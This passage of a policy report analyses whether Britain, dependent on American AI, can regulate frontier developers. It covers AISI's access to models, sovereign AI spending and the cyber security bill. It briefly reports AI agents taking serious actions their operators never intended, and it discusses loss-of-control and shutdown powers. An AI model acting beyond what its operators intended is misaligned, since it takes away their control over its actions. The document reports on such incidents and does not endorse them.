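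Britain could use American test results instead if Washington shared them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it in September. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre has stopped publishing its research. Its staff were also asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which raised doubts about their independence. American officials may still share results privately with British colleagues, but a British regulator could hardly fine a company based on findings it was not allowed to show a court.

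Access therefore enters the bargaining test differently from chips or cloud services. Losing access to models for testing would cost the British economy very little, so L is small. It would instead reduce V, the value of the law, because a law that nobody can enforce prevents less harm. In an invented example, voluntary testing prevents £0.5 billion of harm, a frontier AI law with good access would prevent £2 billion in total, and the same law without access would prevent £0.3 billion. A minister certain of losing access would do better to keep the voluntary arrangement. If the chance of losing it is even, the law is worth £1.15 billion on average and the minister should go ahead. On these figures, the threat works only if the minister thinks the chance of losing access is above about 88%.

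That condition is demanding, and nothing in the September episode comes close to meeting it. The threat would work better on a minister who thought the law would add little to what AISI already learns.

### What Britain has to trade

AISI also gives Britain some leverage. The British government says AISI has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, and Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. ABC News describes AISI's American counterpart as tiny and without a permanent leader. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. A developer cannot get the same test from another government at short notice. American officials also benefit if British testers find a dangerous flaw in a model that American hospitals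 and banks will use.

The speed of the reversal fits this account. In June, Downing Street asked for an exemption from the controls on Anthropic's models, without success. In the autumn, Britain wanted early access for a few specialists whose work might help the United States, and the White House relented within weeks. The June request was for a much larger favour, because it would have opened the models to a whole country while officials still considered them unsafe. This suggests that Britain does better when it asks for access that is useful to the United States.

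There are other explanations for the reversal. American officials may have finished securing the systems they were worried about, in which case British access would have returned without any lobbying. The administration was also becoming less hostile to oversight. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The US also gave up almost nothing by restoring access, so the reversal is poor evidence of British bargaining power. None of the published accounts describes anything that Britain offered in return.

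AISI's expertise did not prevent the request. If American officials had considered British testing indispensable, they would probably have arranged for both countries to examine new models together. The companies may value AISI more than the White House does, since AISI finds faults in their products, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both seen in June what Washington could do to a developer that resisted it. The July incident could also make AISI's expertise less valuable if developers came to doubt that AISI could contain their models.

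According to Butcher, Narayan was due to warn in a speech on 12 October, the day he confirmed the reversal, that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves. The timing suggests that Britain did not regain its access by keeping quiet about regulation, and that ministers did not fear AISI would lose access over such a warning.

### What a legal right would change

Giving AISI a statutory right of access, as some have proposed, would do most to change the companies' position. At present, a developer that agrees to a quiet White House request to withhold its models from AISI loses only some goodwill in London. If British law required the developer to share its models, agreeing could mean a fine. The developer could then tell American officials that it had a legal duty to share them and that a request did not release it from that duty.

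The American government could respond with an order blocking access. The June directive made no exception for allied governments, and a similar licence requirement under American export law could forbid a company to let British officials use a model. If British and American law conflicted, a company would almost certainly obey American law. A British right of access would therefore not guarantee access, but to block it the American government would have to issue a formal order that companies could challenge. After the protests over the June directive, it might hesitate to do that to an ally's safety testers.

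Parliament would also have to decide which models the right covered. Keeping a model off the British market, the obvious penalty for refusing access, would have had no effect on Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not offered it in Britain. A right that applied only to products on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1 either, although that model started the dispute. Parliament could instead cover the underlying model behind any product sold in Britain. Since Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share an underlying model, AISI could have demanded a version without safeguards as a condition of selling Fable 5.1 to British customers. Anthropic might then have delayed Fable 5.1 in Britain, and ministers would have had to explain the delay to businesses.

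British courts could enforce the duty more easily against companies with a substantial presence in the country. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both have staff and assets in London, although their most sensitive models could stay on servers in the United States.

A statute would help less with the informal part of the work. A developer's engineers have to prepare a version without safeguards, explain odd results and fix what the testers find. Parliament can require a company to hand over a model by a certain date with the filters off, but it cannot easily make the engineers helpful. AISI would therefore still need developers' goodwill, and it would keep more of it if testing continued to give developers something they wanted.

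## 2025 and 2026: the argument over sovereign AI and the money spent on it

By the autumn of 2026 almost everyone in British technology policy wanted "sovereign AI", but they meant different things by it. Broadly, the term means a country's ability to control or choose the AI systems it relies on. Ministers said they were investing £1.6 billion in it. If the investment makes Britain less vulnerable to threats, it will also be easier to pass a frontier AI law.

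Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that AI sovereignty meant having enough "strategic leverage" to be sure of continued access to critical inputs, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. He thought Britain could achieve this by securing enough chips, buying from a wider range of suppliers and eventually building its own technology. In July he wrote that the government saw the problem "less as an issue of dependence on any single country" than as overreliance on narrow supply chains.

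That was an odd thing to write. A month earlier, the US government had shut other countries out of Anthropic's newest models, and a wider choice of American suppliers does not protect against such an order.

### Accepting dependence and bargaining over terms

The first argument for accepting dependence is cost. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) conclude that self-sufficiency is too expensive and too slow for almost every country except the United States and China, which control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Training an advanced general-purpose model costs more than £1 billion, according to *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge. The government's £1.6 billion would therefore pay for one such model and leave little for the next.

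Song and colleagues think that refusing the best foreign systems would damage sovereignty, because a country without them would fall behind countries that use them. They describe three aims that no state can maximise at the same time: control over its own technology, access to the most capable systems, and consistency between its industrial, regulatory and foreign policies. For example, a rule that hospitals must use only British models would increase control but reduce access. They would prefer governments to combine their departments' demand and negotiate as one large customer.

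They want governments to keep some computing capacity at home for services such as health care, in case foreign access fails, and to become indispensable in some part of the AI industry. But their first priority is access to frontier models, and they think the instinct to regulate foreign technology more strictly is counterproductive. Their position gives a minister more reason to hesitate over a frontier AI law than any other in this debate.

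But the American government can override any terms a supplier agrees to. In June 2026, British customers lost access to Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else, however good their contracts were. In July 2026, Oxford Martin School researchers told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems. An agreement between governments might offer more protection, but Britain would have to give something in return. According to Song and colleagues, the United Arab Emirates secured American computing power by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China. Washington could instead ask Britain for concessions on regulation.

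### Pooling with other middle powers

*Locked in*, published in November 2026 by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, treats the American restrictions as evidence that Britain might become unable to regulate a dangerous technology on its own terms. Powell, Prakash and Jung, who wrote the paper, doubt that Britain could control a chokepoint alone, even after ambitious reform. They recommend that Britain manage its dependence on American frontier models by joining other middle powers that have substantial capabilities to contribute, and they argue that these countries could become indispensable together.

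In July, Chatham House suggested that NATO members could agree common standards for cloud services, so that they could buy together and switch suppliers more easily. It also suggested that Britain could build enough computing capacity at home to run AI for critical services, and offer any surplus to its own start-ups and universities and to a technology stack shared with other middle powers. Another suggestion was for Britain to use its AI fund to back open-source developers in Europe and the Commonwealth. By October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) was urging Britain to take a lead.

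Pooling would affect the second half of the bargaining test, which is whether the sender would gain more than it lost by carrying out a threat. In the earlier example, Washington threatened to withhold the newest models for six months, which would cost the American side £0.5 billion and gain it £1 billion. Suppose Britain's partners had promised to respond by moving contracts worth £1 billion away from American suppliers. If they were certain to do so, Washington would lose £1.5 billion to gain £1 billion, and its threat would no longer be credible. If Washington thought there was only a 40% chance that they would, its expected loss would be £0.9 billion and the threat would still be credible. The promise would therefore undermine the threat only if Washington thought the partners were more likely than not to keep it.

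That is a lot to ask, because each partner would hurt its own interests by defending a British law. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. A Dutch government seems very unlikely to stop ASML's exports over a dispute about model testing in London.

Middle powers' record so far is not encouraging either. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of everything from minerals to models. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The EU joined in late June 2026, after initial opposition from France and in the same month that Washington cut EU citizens off from Anthropic's models. Brookings argues that middle powers will keep joining American frameworks until they build one of their own.

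Countries can start with less than a mutual defence pact, though. Common cloud standards would help Britain leave a supplier even if no one ever retaliated on its behalf. Britain already follows, to some extent, all four approaches that Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists for middle powers: sharing, specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, and hedging by using AI from several countries.

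### Using public money and competition law

ai@cam's complaint is that Britain pays for AI research but seldom buys the results. The government supports laboratories and start-ups, while public bodies buy their AI from established foreign companies. Without a large customer at home, a British company struggles to earn revenue or prove that its product works, so it moves abroad or sells itself. The brief gives the example of Tract, an AI company that closed after two years. Its founders described the British market as too small, fragmented and resistant to change.

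ai@cam's remedy is for the state to become an "anchor customer", whose early contracts help a young company raise money and win other buyers. Turobov (2025), also writing from Cambridge, would go further and reserve a rising share of public AI spending for domestic firms. ai@cam also wants competition law to stop large suppliers locking customers in. IPPR's *Bottleneck Britain* similarly argues for using the 2024 competition act, under which the CMA has proposed tighter oversight of Microsoft.

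In its November 2025 brief, ai@cam said that policymakers sideline competition policy when they see intervention as a threat to foreign investment, and that pursuing such investment could create pressure to adopt the rules investors prefer. OpenAI has since cited regulation as a reason for pausing Stargate UK. ai@cam's warning was reasonable, although the CMA's later action against Microsoft shows that ministers' wish for investment does not always prevail.

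A preference for British suppliers would conflict with the government's purchasing rules. A minister told the Lords that public bodies do not choose or exclude suppliers purely because of their nationality, according to Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund*. The industry group TechUK wants to keep this policy, and would define sovereignty by how much control the customer has (MLex's *Define digital sovereignty around control, UK industry group says* (2026)). That definition is sensible for everyday control, but it can't leave out nationality altogether, since the June order applied to Anthropic because it is an American company.

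A British supplier may itself depend on American ones. If a hospital buys an AI service from a Manchester start-up that runs it on Amazon's cloud, it helps a British company grow but would lose the service in an American cut-off as quickly as if it had bought from an American company. Public purchasing would reduce exposure only if officials asked what the product runs on as well as who sells it.

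### Open source and public code

Other campaigners care less about who makes a technology than about whether its users can inspect and change it. Open-source software comes with its source code and permission to modify it. In evidence quoted by the House of Lords Library, the Open Rights Group argues that a government with the code can fix a program itself or hire another company to maintain it, so it never depends on one vendor. The group's *UK needs digital sovereignty strategy to address threats* presents this as a defence against sanctions and the withdrawal of services.

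The Open Rights Group cites the case of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, who lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions, as proof that the danger is real. Microsoft acknowledges that the prosecutor was disconnected but says it never suspended its services to the court itself. At least one of the court's judges has since reportedly lost her Google and Amazon accounts. These cases show that sanctions can reach individuals, but they are much smaller than the shutdown of a government's computer systems that the group fears.

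OpenUK, which represents the open-technology industry, supports open source for a different reason. Its chief executive, Amanda Brock, says that 96% of commercial software depends to some extent on open-source code written by contributors from many countries, so governments should open technology up and stop policing where it comes from. She also claims that attacks on American companies in the name of sovereignty contributed directly to the Trump administration's tariffs. If she is right, talking about sovereignty carries some of the same risk as regulating. But the administration had many reasons for its tariffs, and she offers no way to separate this one from the rest.

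France has gone further than Britain. Darling's New Statesman article *Who owns the future?* cites a Harvard Business School study that associated France's preference for open source in public purchasing with a 9–18% annual rise in technology start-ups. The French government also plans to replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with its own video-calling program for 200,000 civil servants by 2027.

Open source works best for ordinary software. It helps with models too, but someone abroad still decides whether to release the next version. Open models are also harder to regulate. A frontier AI law can require OpenAI to fix or withdraw a model on its servers, but no single company can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Relying on open models would make Britain harder to cut off, but would give it less control over the models in use.

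### The industry's case

UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 British AI businesses, asked the government in October 2026 to include a sovereign AI action plan in the coming budget. Woollacott (2026), in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*, reports that UKAI considers the present approach too fragmented. UKAI's members would receive much of the money such a plan might provide. BT, which sells network and data-centre services, has a similar interest. It commissioned a report by the consultancy Assembly that found digital sovereignty could bring Britain large economic benefits.

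Their argument still deserves an answer, because every other approach assumes that Britain has companies worth buying from or investing in, and it has few large ones. Forbes's 2026 list of the 50 most promising private AI companies included 44 from the United States and one from Britain, Synthesia.

The evidence is mixed on whether more public money would help. A Lords committee warned in November 2025 that Britain risked becoming an "incubator economy", whose young companies move abroad as they grow. The government replied that Britain's venture capital market was the third largest in the world. Both may be right, since a country with plenty of venture capital can still lose companies as they grow. In that case, subsidies for start-ups would partly benefit whoever bought them later, as Google bought DeepMind.

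### What the MPs found

In July 2026, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in *Science diplomacy* (2026) that Britain had "no coherent strategic framework". They were criticising the lack of a plan for using British research to advance diplomatic and economic goals, according to SCL's *This week’s Tech-law round-up* (2026), although commentators often apply the phrase to AI sovereignty. Such a plan would name priority partners and technologies and state each partnership's purpose, according to the committee chair's statement in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*.

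The committee separately called for an AI sovereignty strategy, warning that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, told Computer Weekly that Britain risked having its access cut off "at the whim of its partners". Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) notes that the previous Conservative government had a scheme for deciding which technologies Britain should own, which it should develop with others and which it only needed access to.

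Two other reports gave better evidence that sovereignty policy lacked direction. In May the same committee said the government had no clear strategy for deciding where sovereign capability mattered most. The Business and Trade Committee had already complained that ministers would not identify which dependencies were unacceptable. This criticism is more damaging, because without a list of unacceptable dependencies nobody can judge whether the money is going to the right place.

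### The Sovereign AI fund

The Sovereign AI Unit grew out of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and has £500 million. It began investing in April 2026 under James Wise and Joséphine Kant, who both came from venture capital. It mostly buys small stakes in young companies on commercial terms, for £5 million to £10 million each (Tech.eu, *Sovereign AI moving at speed*, 2026). In May the unit, which calls itself Sovereign AI, announced that it was also backing the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs (Sovereign AI, 2026).

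Sovereign AI's first investment was in Callosum, a company founded in Cambridge that writes software for running AI across different makes of chip. Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026) describes it as matching models and tasks to the most suitable hardware. If the software works well, it will make customers less dependent on Nvidia and its CUDA platform, but it will do little to reduce American leverage until someone outside the United States builds a competitive accelerator.

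Six other companies received time on public supercomputers at the launch. The UK government said that in some cases the fund would get first refusal on a later investment. A successful company can have up to a million GPU hours on Isambard-AI (University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*), equal to about 114 chips running for a year, or 2% of the machine. That is a lot of computing for a start-up but far too little to train a frontier model. The company doesn't need an American cloud provider because a British university runs the machine, although the chips are Nvidia's.

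The fund can also pay companies as a customer. It planned research contracts of up to £5 million each, totalling £96 million, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*. The government later opened what appears to be the same scheme as a £100 million competition for start-ups working on problems such as hospital waiting lists and cyber security (UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). The International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*, a note for American exporters, also describes grants for datasets and automated laboratories, and plans for a larger programme of up to $215 million (about £160 million).

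If the contracts and the larger grant programme all come out of the £500 million, about £244 million is left for buying shares. That would pay for between 24 and 49 investments of the usual size. Ministers pledged another £60 million in October. Wise has defended the small investments by arguing that they can change a company's course, which is probably true of a start-up with ten employees, but they won't pay for a frontier laboratory.

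### The AI hardware plan

The AI hardware plan of June 2026 promises the larger sum, £1.1 billion of public and private investment. Most of this, £750 million, is for a new public research computer, according to the House of Lords Library. Another £120 million is for innovation programmes and £80 million is for training. The remaining £150 million is the maximum that the state-owned British Business Bank will put into a venture fund led by Playground Global, an American investment firm.

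The new computer will combine several kinds of chip. The government has set aside £400 million of the computer's budget for specialised designs, and hopes that young British chip companies will win some of the work. A promised order of this size could help them considerably, because new chips are expensive to design and few customers want to be the first to use them. The remaining £350 million has to cover everything else, probably including many American accelerators.

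Even with a successful chip of its own, Britain would still partly depend on other countries. It has no factory that can make advanced AI chips, so production would probably take place in Taiwan. Most chip designers also use American design software, so the US government might still be able to restrict a chip designed in Bristol and made in Taiwan. That would be harder than refusing a licence to export Nvidia chips, and a British designer would have a strong incentive to help British customers get round the restriction.

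eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* makes the more basic objection that owning computers does not guarantee access to frontier models. The new machine could have run open models during the June shutdown, but not Fable 5.

### The Cloud Challenge Book

The Government Digital Service's Cloud Challenge Book of July 2026 asks for two cloud regions under British jurisdiction. Its wording would allow the same American company to run both, which could be an expensive mistake. A public service could move from one region to the other after a fire or a power cut, but an American order to the company would apply to both. To protect the service from such an order, at least one region would need an operator that American law does not reach, and the software would have to run there without the American company's help.

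Because the book is only a statement of demand, the money would have to come from contracts such as those under the National Cloud Infrastructure Programme, which the hardware plan describes as worth several billion pounds.

| Measure | Sum | What it buys | Whose chips | Dependence it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI fund: shares | Perhaps £244m of £500m | Stakes in start-ups | Each company's choice, mostly American | Little directly; chip vendor if Callosum succeeds |
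| Sovereign AI fund: computer time | Up to 1m GPU hours per company | Use of Isambard-AI | Nvidia | Cloud provider |
| Sovereign AI fund: contracts | £96m | Research for public services | Supplier's choice | Application companies |
| Hardware plan: computer | £750m | Public research machine | Mixed, with £400m for specialised designs | Cloud provider, and in time chip vendor |
| Hardware plan: the rest | About £350m | Research, training, venture capital | Future British designs | Chip vendor, in the long term |
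| Cloud Challenge Book | None of its own | A specification for cloud regions | Not the main concern, probably Nvidia for AI | Cloud provider, if the operator is outside American control |

No measure in the table would have kept a frontier model running in June. The most likely ways to keep one running are to have a British frontier developer, which the fund is too small to create, or an open model good enough to replace the American ones.

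### Are the fund's companies British?

Tom Darling runs The New Contract, a campaign group that obtained information about the fund through a freedom-of-information request. He reports that more than a third of the companies the fund has backed are American-owned, and that the government attached no conditions to its investments. In his view, this means the state cannot stop a company from moving abroad or selling itself to a large American company.

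The first claim is plausible, but Darling does not name the companies, say how many there are or explain how he defines ownership. The fund had backed seven companies at its launch, and Isomorphic Labs makes eight. "More than one in three" could therefore mean only three of the eight, and reclassifying one of those three would bring the share below a third.

The count also depends on how a British company is defined. Many start-ups with British founders and staff set up an American parent company because American investors prefer to buy shares in one, and a strict count would class these start-ups as American-owned. Isomorphic Labs is hard to classify because it has its headquarters in London and a British chief executive, Demis Hassabis, but began in 2021 as a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The count may also include companies that received only computer time. Sovereign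 AI's *Frequently asked questions* treats these as a separate category from the companies in which the fund holds shares.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, gave the claim some independent support in The Times in April, when she wrote that there were signs that some of the firms receiving investment or public computer time were based in Silicon Valley. Her complaint was about copyright, and she did not use Darling's data.

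His second claim goes too far. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block a takeover that threatens national security, or impose conditions on it, whether or not the fund has negotiated a right to do so. But the Act doesn't stop a company from moving its staff to California, and a government that wants investment may hesitate to use it. A condition agreed in advance, such as a duty to keep supplying British public services after a sale, would be easier to enforce.

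A company with an American parent still has value to Britain, since its engineers work here and pay tax. But the US government can send orders to the parent, which is the problem the fund is supposed to reduce.

### How small is £1.6 billion?

The £1.6 billion total combines the £500 million fund and the £1.1 billion hardware plan. Narayan described the total as money "we are investing", although some of it is private. Payments for the supercomputer and the fund's contracts will also be spread over several years.

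Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in January 2025 that the company would spend about $80 billion (roughly £60 billion) on AI data centres in a single financial year. At that rate, Microsoft was spending the equivalent of Britain's £1.6 billion about every ten days, and its budget has grown since. In Britain alone, the capital half of Microsoft's $30 billion pledge averages about £2.75 billion a year.

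The comparison shows that Britain cannot compete with the hyperscalers on size. It is a weaker guide to whether the money is well spent, because Microsoft is building for customers all over the world, while Britain needs only enough capacity to weaken a threat. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per chip, including the surrounding infrastructure. At that price, 8,000 accelerators, as many as in the first phase of Stargate UK, would cost about £330 million. They would not be enough to train a frontier model, but they could run a good open model for many public services.

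### What the public thinks

Opinion polls suggest that the public shares the concern, though several come from organisations with a commercial interest in the results. Proton, a Swiss company that offers a private alternative to Google's email, surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and found that 74% were concerned about Europe's reliance on American apps and services and 57% would switch to European ones when possible (TechRadar's *Brits are turning their backs on US Big Tech*). The margin of error for a sample of that size is about three percentage points. A bigger problem is that people may not do as they say, since "when possible" lets them decide that switching is too much trouble.

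*The Global Technology Race*, a poll by the communications consultancy FGS Global, used nationally representative samples in Britain and five other rich countries. It found strong support for technological sovereignty, a subject on which FGS Global advises companies, and some willingness to pay more for domestic products. The combined result could hide large differences between countries such as France and Britain.

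The research company Focaldata found that few British voters had heard of digital sovereignty, but that voters consistently preferred limits on foreign ownership of digital infrastructure and national rules independent of the United States and the EU. It concluded that these preferences influenced voting more than views on migration, climate change or the NHS did. That is hard to believe when so few voters had heard of the issue. More likely, people like the policies once a survey has explained them, but would vote on other issues.

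*Digital sovereignty should be about choice, not walls* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November 2026 most British people regarded dependence on foreign technology as a matter of national security. For a minister, the useful part is the public's preference for national rules. A government that passed a frontier AI law and faced American retaliation could probably count on some public sympathy, at least until services stopped working.

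### Self-sufficiency, substitutes or useful assets

None of the main participants proposes complete self-sufficiency, because it would be too expensive. It would bring L, the loss from being cut off, close to zero, but Britain would need its own chip factories, cloud companies and frontier laboratories. Long before they were ready, Britain would have spent far more on them than it could lose from any plausible threat.

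Preparing substitutes for critical uses is much cheaper. In *Sovereignty by design*, a report for the think tank Re:State, Feeney (2026) proposes setting security requirements according to how sensitive each system is. Benefit payments and hospital records might need a tested replacement outside American control, while a museum's website could stay where it is. Suppose half of the £30 billion loss in the earlier example came from failures in essential services, and substitutes prevented that half. A complete cut-off would then cost £15 billion. The threat of one would deter ministers from passing a law worth £2 billion only if they thought the law raised the risk of a cut-off by more than 13 percentage points, compared with 7 without the substitutes.

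Substitutes would do much less against a threat to withhold the newest models for six months. Most of the loss would fall on businesses and researchers who want the best model available, and no British replacement would satisfy them. To deter such a threat, Britain would need something the American side would miss. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological chokepoints* recommends that middle powers look for areas where they can gain this kind of leverage while still trading openly. AISI's testing is Britain's best current source of leverage, and chip design might become another.

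An asset gives Britain leverage only if the government can withhold it and would be willing to. Arm's designs are in chips all over the world, but Arm belongs to SoftBank, and Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. Ministers would hesitate to stop AISI from testing American models, because that would make British users less safe.

Most of the £1.6 billion supports research and young companies that might produce such assets in ten years, provided the companies remain British. Substitutes for essential services could be ready much sooner, perhaps before a frontier AI law came into force. The government's cloud contracts are large enough to pay for them. But if the hyperscalers win those contracts on the usual terms, the state will become more dependent on them, and the contracts will cost more than it has so far promised to spend on reducing that dependence.

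## August to December 2026: can a dependent Britain regulate frontier developers?

The frontier AI bill had still not appeared by December 2026, but ministers had begun adding AI to a bill already before Parliament, on the cyber security of essential services. One critic thinks an amendment ministers tabled in October would let Britain inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, including the American ones that supply most of its models.

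### A bill about hospitals and power stations

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). The bill tightens the rules on how providers of health care, energy, water and other essential services must protect their computer systems. It also extends regulation to large data centres and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT, according to a July 2026 Lords debate published by Westminster Brief. Companies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

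Peers who followed the bill closely were unsure whether it covered AI developers. In August, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of the bill's definitions. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), she wanted to find out whether that definition already covered large language models and AI agents.

Ministers became more interested after several accidents that summer. On 7 September, Narayan told MPs about AI agents that had taken serious actions their operators never intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported such incidents. Five weeks later, Narayan announced that the government was considering how the bill could address "loss of control" as well as ordinary hacking (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He mentioned finding out about near misses and sharing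 lessons from AI incidents as possible measures.

### The October amendment

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest purpose of helping the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would set the details later in secondary legislation (rules made under powers in an Act), after consulting industry.

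*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article for UnHerd (Smith, 2026), describes much broader powers. According to Smith, ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers run their own tests, and politicians could penalise companies that refused. Both accounts may be right, because governments often take a wide power for a narrow purpose and decide later how much of it to use.

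A foreign developer would come within the bill through its British customers. Suppose an electricity company uses an American model to help run its network. The bill regulates the electricity company and lets the company's regulator designate an important supplier as a "critical supplier", which then has duties of its own. Smith argues that the model's developer could qualify, wherever it has its headquarters.

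Smith also thinks a developer could be designated when a customer builds on its open-weight model, one that anyone may download. That seems less certain, because a developer that published its model a year ago may have no contract with an electricity company that uses it and may not know about the use. OpenAI and Anthropic would be easier to designate because they sell a continuing service. Lord Ravensdale proposed reserving designation for suppliers whose failure could do widespread damage, but companies whose models run in many essential services might well meet that test.

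Designation would give a developer an unusual way to put pressure on ministers. The developer could escape the duties by refusing to sell to British hospitals and power companies, and would lose little revenue because most of its business is with other customers. Ministers would find the disruption to hospitals and power companies especially hard to ignore. A regulator should therefore check that essential services have an alternative before designating their supplier.

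As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches. If ministers applied the same maximum to AI developers, a developer with an annual turnover of £20 billion could be fined £800 million. But the fine would be difficult to collect if the developer had few British assets, and ministers would have to expect a complaint from the US government.

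The bill had not become law by the end of November. Smith expected the Lords debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the new clause, but on 30 November the government said it would table another amendment, so Parliament had at least one more chance to change the text. This amendment would commit the government to reviewing whether the bill should cover government services too. After the bill passes, ministers will still have to make the secondary legislation, and a government that feared an American reaction could put that off.

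The timing counts against the idea that Britain was afraid to act. The government sought powers that could apply to American developers only a week after Narayan confirmed that AISI had kept its early access to those developers' models, and two months after Washington threatened tariffs over digital taxes.

### The August amendments on risky suppliers

The government had already tabled separate amendments in August that would let ministers give "vendor-related directions" to organisations providing essential services or goods if a supplier's product could endanger national security. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, describes the result as a potential ban on buying from risky vendors.

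Before giving a direction, a minister would have to consider it necessary and proportionate to the risk. The minister could then tell a water company, for example, to stop using a product, remove it, or hire an approved security expert. The company and the supplier could normally comment first, but the minister could skip that step, or order them to keep the direction secret, on national-security grounds. Ministers could also set up a scheme requiring companies to refer certain contracts to the government for a decision.

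The text names no country and applies wherever the supplier is based. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) reports that the plans concern companies linked to hostile states, which makes China and Russia the obvious targets. But a minister could legally use the same power on an American supplier.

A minister could even use it to reduce dependence on the United States, though there is no sign that ministers plan to. It allows them to require steps designed to mitigate the effects of a risk on an essential service. If they decided that relying on a model another government could withdraw endangered national security, they could tell a hospital or a power company to keep a tested alternative ready. Washington would have little reason to object, because no American company would have to change its product or leave the British market.

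A vendor-related direction binds the British customer. It is much easier to enforce than an order to a laboratory in California, because the customer has British premises and managers. But it protects only the organisations that receive one, and does not regulate how the developer trains or tests its models.

### The power to switch a model off

The peers Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding wanted to go further and proposed "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems. A minister could use them only with reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that AI had contributed, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Data-centre operators and AI companies would have to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, hold regular emergency exercises and keep a secure line open to the government.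 Failing to prepare could bring up to two years in prison.

Clement-Jones also proposed giving AISI the power to set safety standards, inspect certain frontier systems and order a provider to suspend one. This would make AISI, which now depends on developers' goodwill, their regulator. Developers might become less open with it, but it would no longer need their consent to inspect those systems.

*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) discusses the peers' call for emergency powers alongside Britain's reliance on foreign technology. The two issues interact. A British minister could order a data centre in Wales to stop running a dangerous model, but copies in Texas would keep running, and attackers could still use them against British targets. The order would also cut off British companies that relied on the model, so it would disrupt them less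 if they had an alternative.

On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers of their own to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national-security risks. Narayan's statement of 12 October set out the government's plans in some detail but did not mention such a power. Between those dates, Britain had been negotiating with Washington over AISI's access to models. Ministers may have left the power out to protect those talks, which would be anticipatory restraint, but no document or witness connects the omission with the negotiations. They may equally have found the power hard to draft in five weeks, or still have been working on it.

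### "Guardrails for growth"

MPs gave the government a much longer list in November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee has a government majority, with Labour MPs holding seven of its eleven seats. For each gap, the table gives the nearest British measure and a rough judgement of how likely the US would be to retaliate against a rule that filled it.

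| Gap | Nearest British measure in late 2026 | Exposure to retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | International standards that AISI is preparing | Low |
| Legal power to obtain models for testing | Voluntary access; perhaps the October amendment | Medium |
| Independent checks on safety claims | AISI tests, by agreement | Medium |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | No binding rule | High |
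| Safety evidence before release | Perhaps the October amendment | Medium to high |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Cyber bill, with AI rules to follow | Low |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | Peers' proposals | High if used |
| Safeguards before irreversible release | No binding rule | Low to medium |
| Liability and compensation | No rule specific to frontier AI | Medium |
| Protection for whistleblowers | General employment law | Low |

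"Irreversible release" means publishing a model's weights, which a developer cannot take back. Washington is less likely to retaliate against British restrictions on such releases because, as the committee points out, Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models. American companies that compete with them might even welcome the restrictions.

The committee recommended ways to close every gap, including the lack of power to halt a model. It praised AISI but stressed that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models nor action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention.

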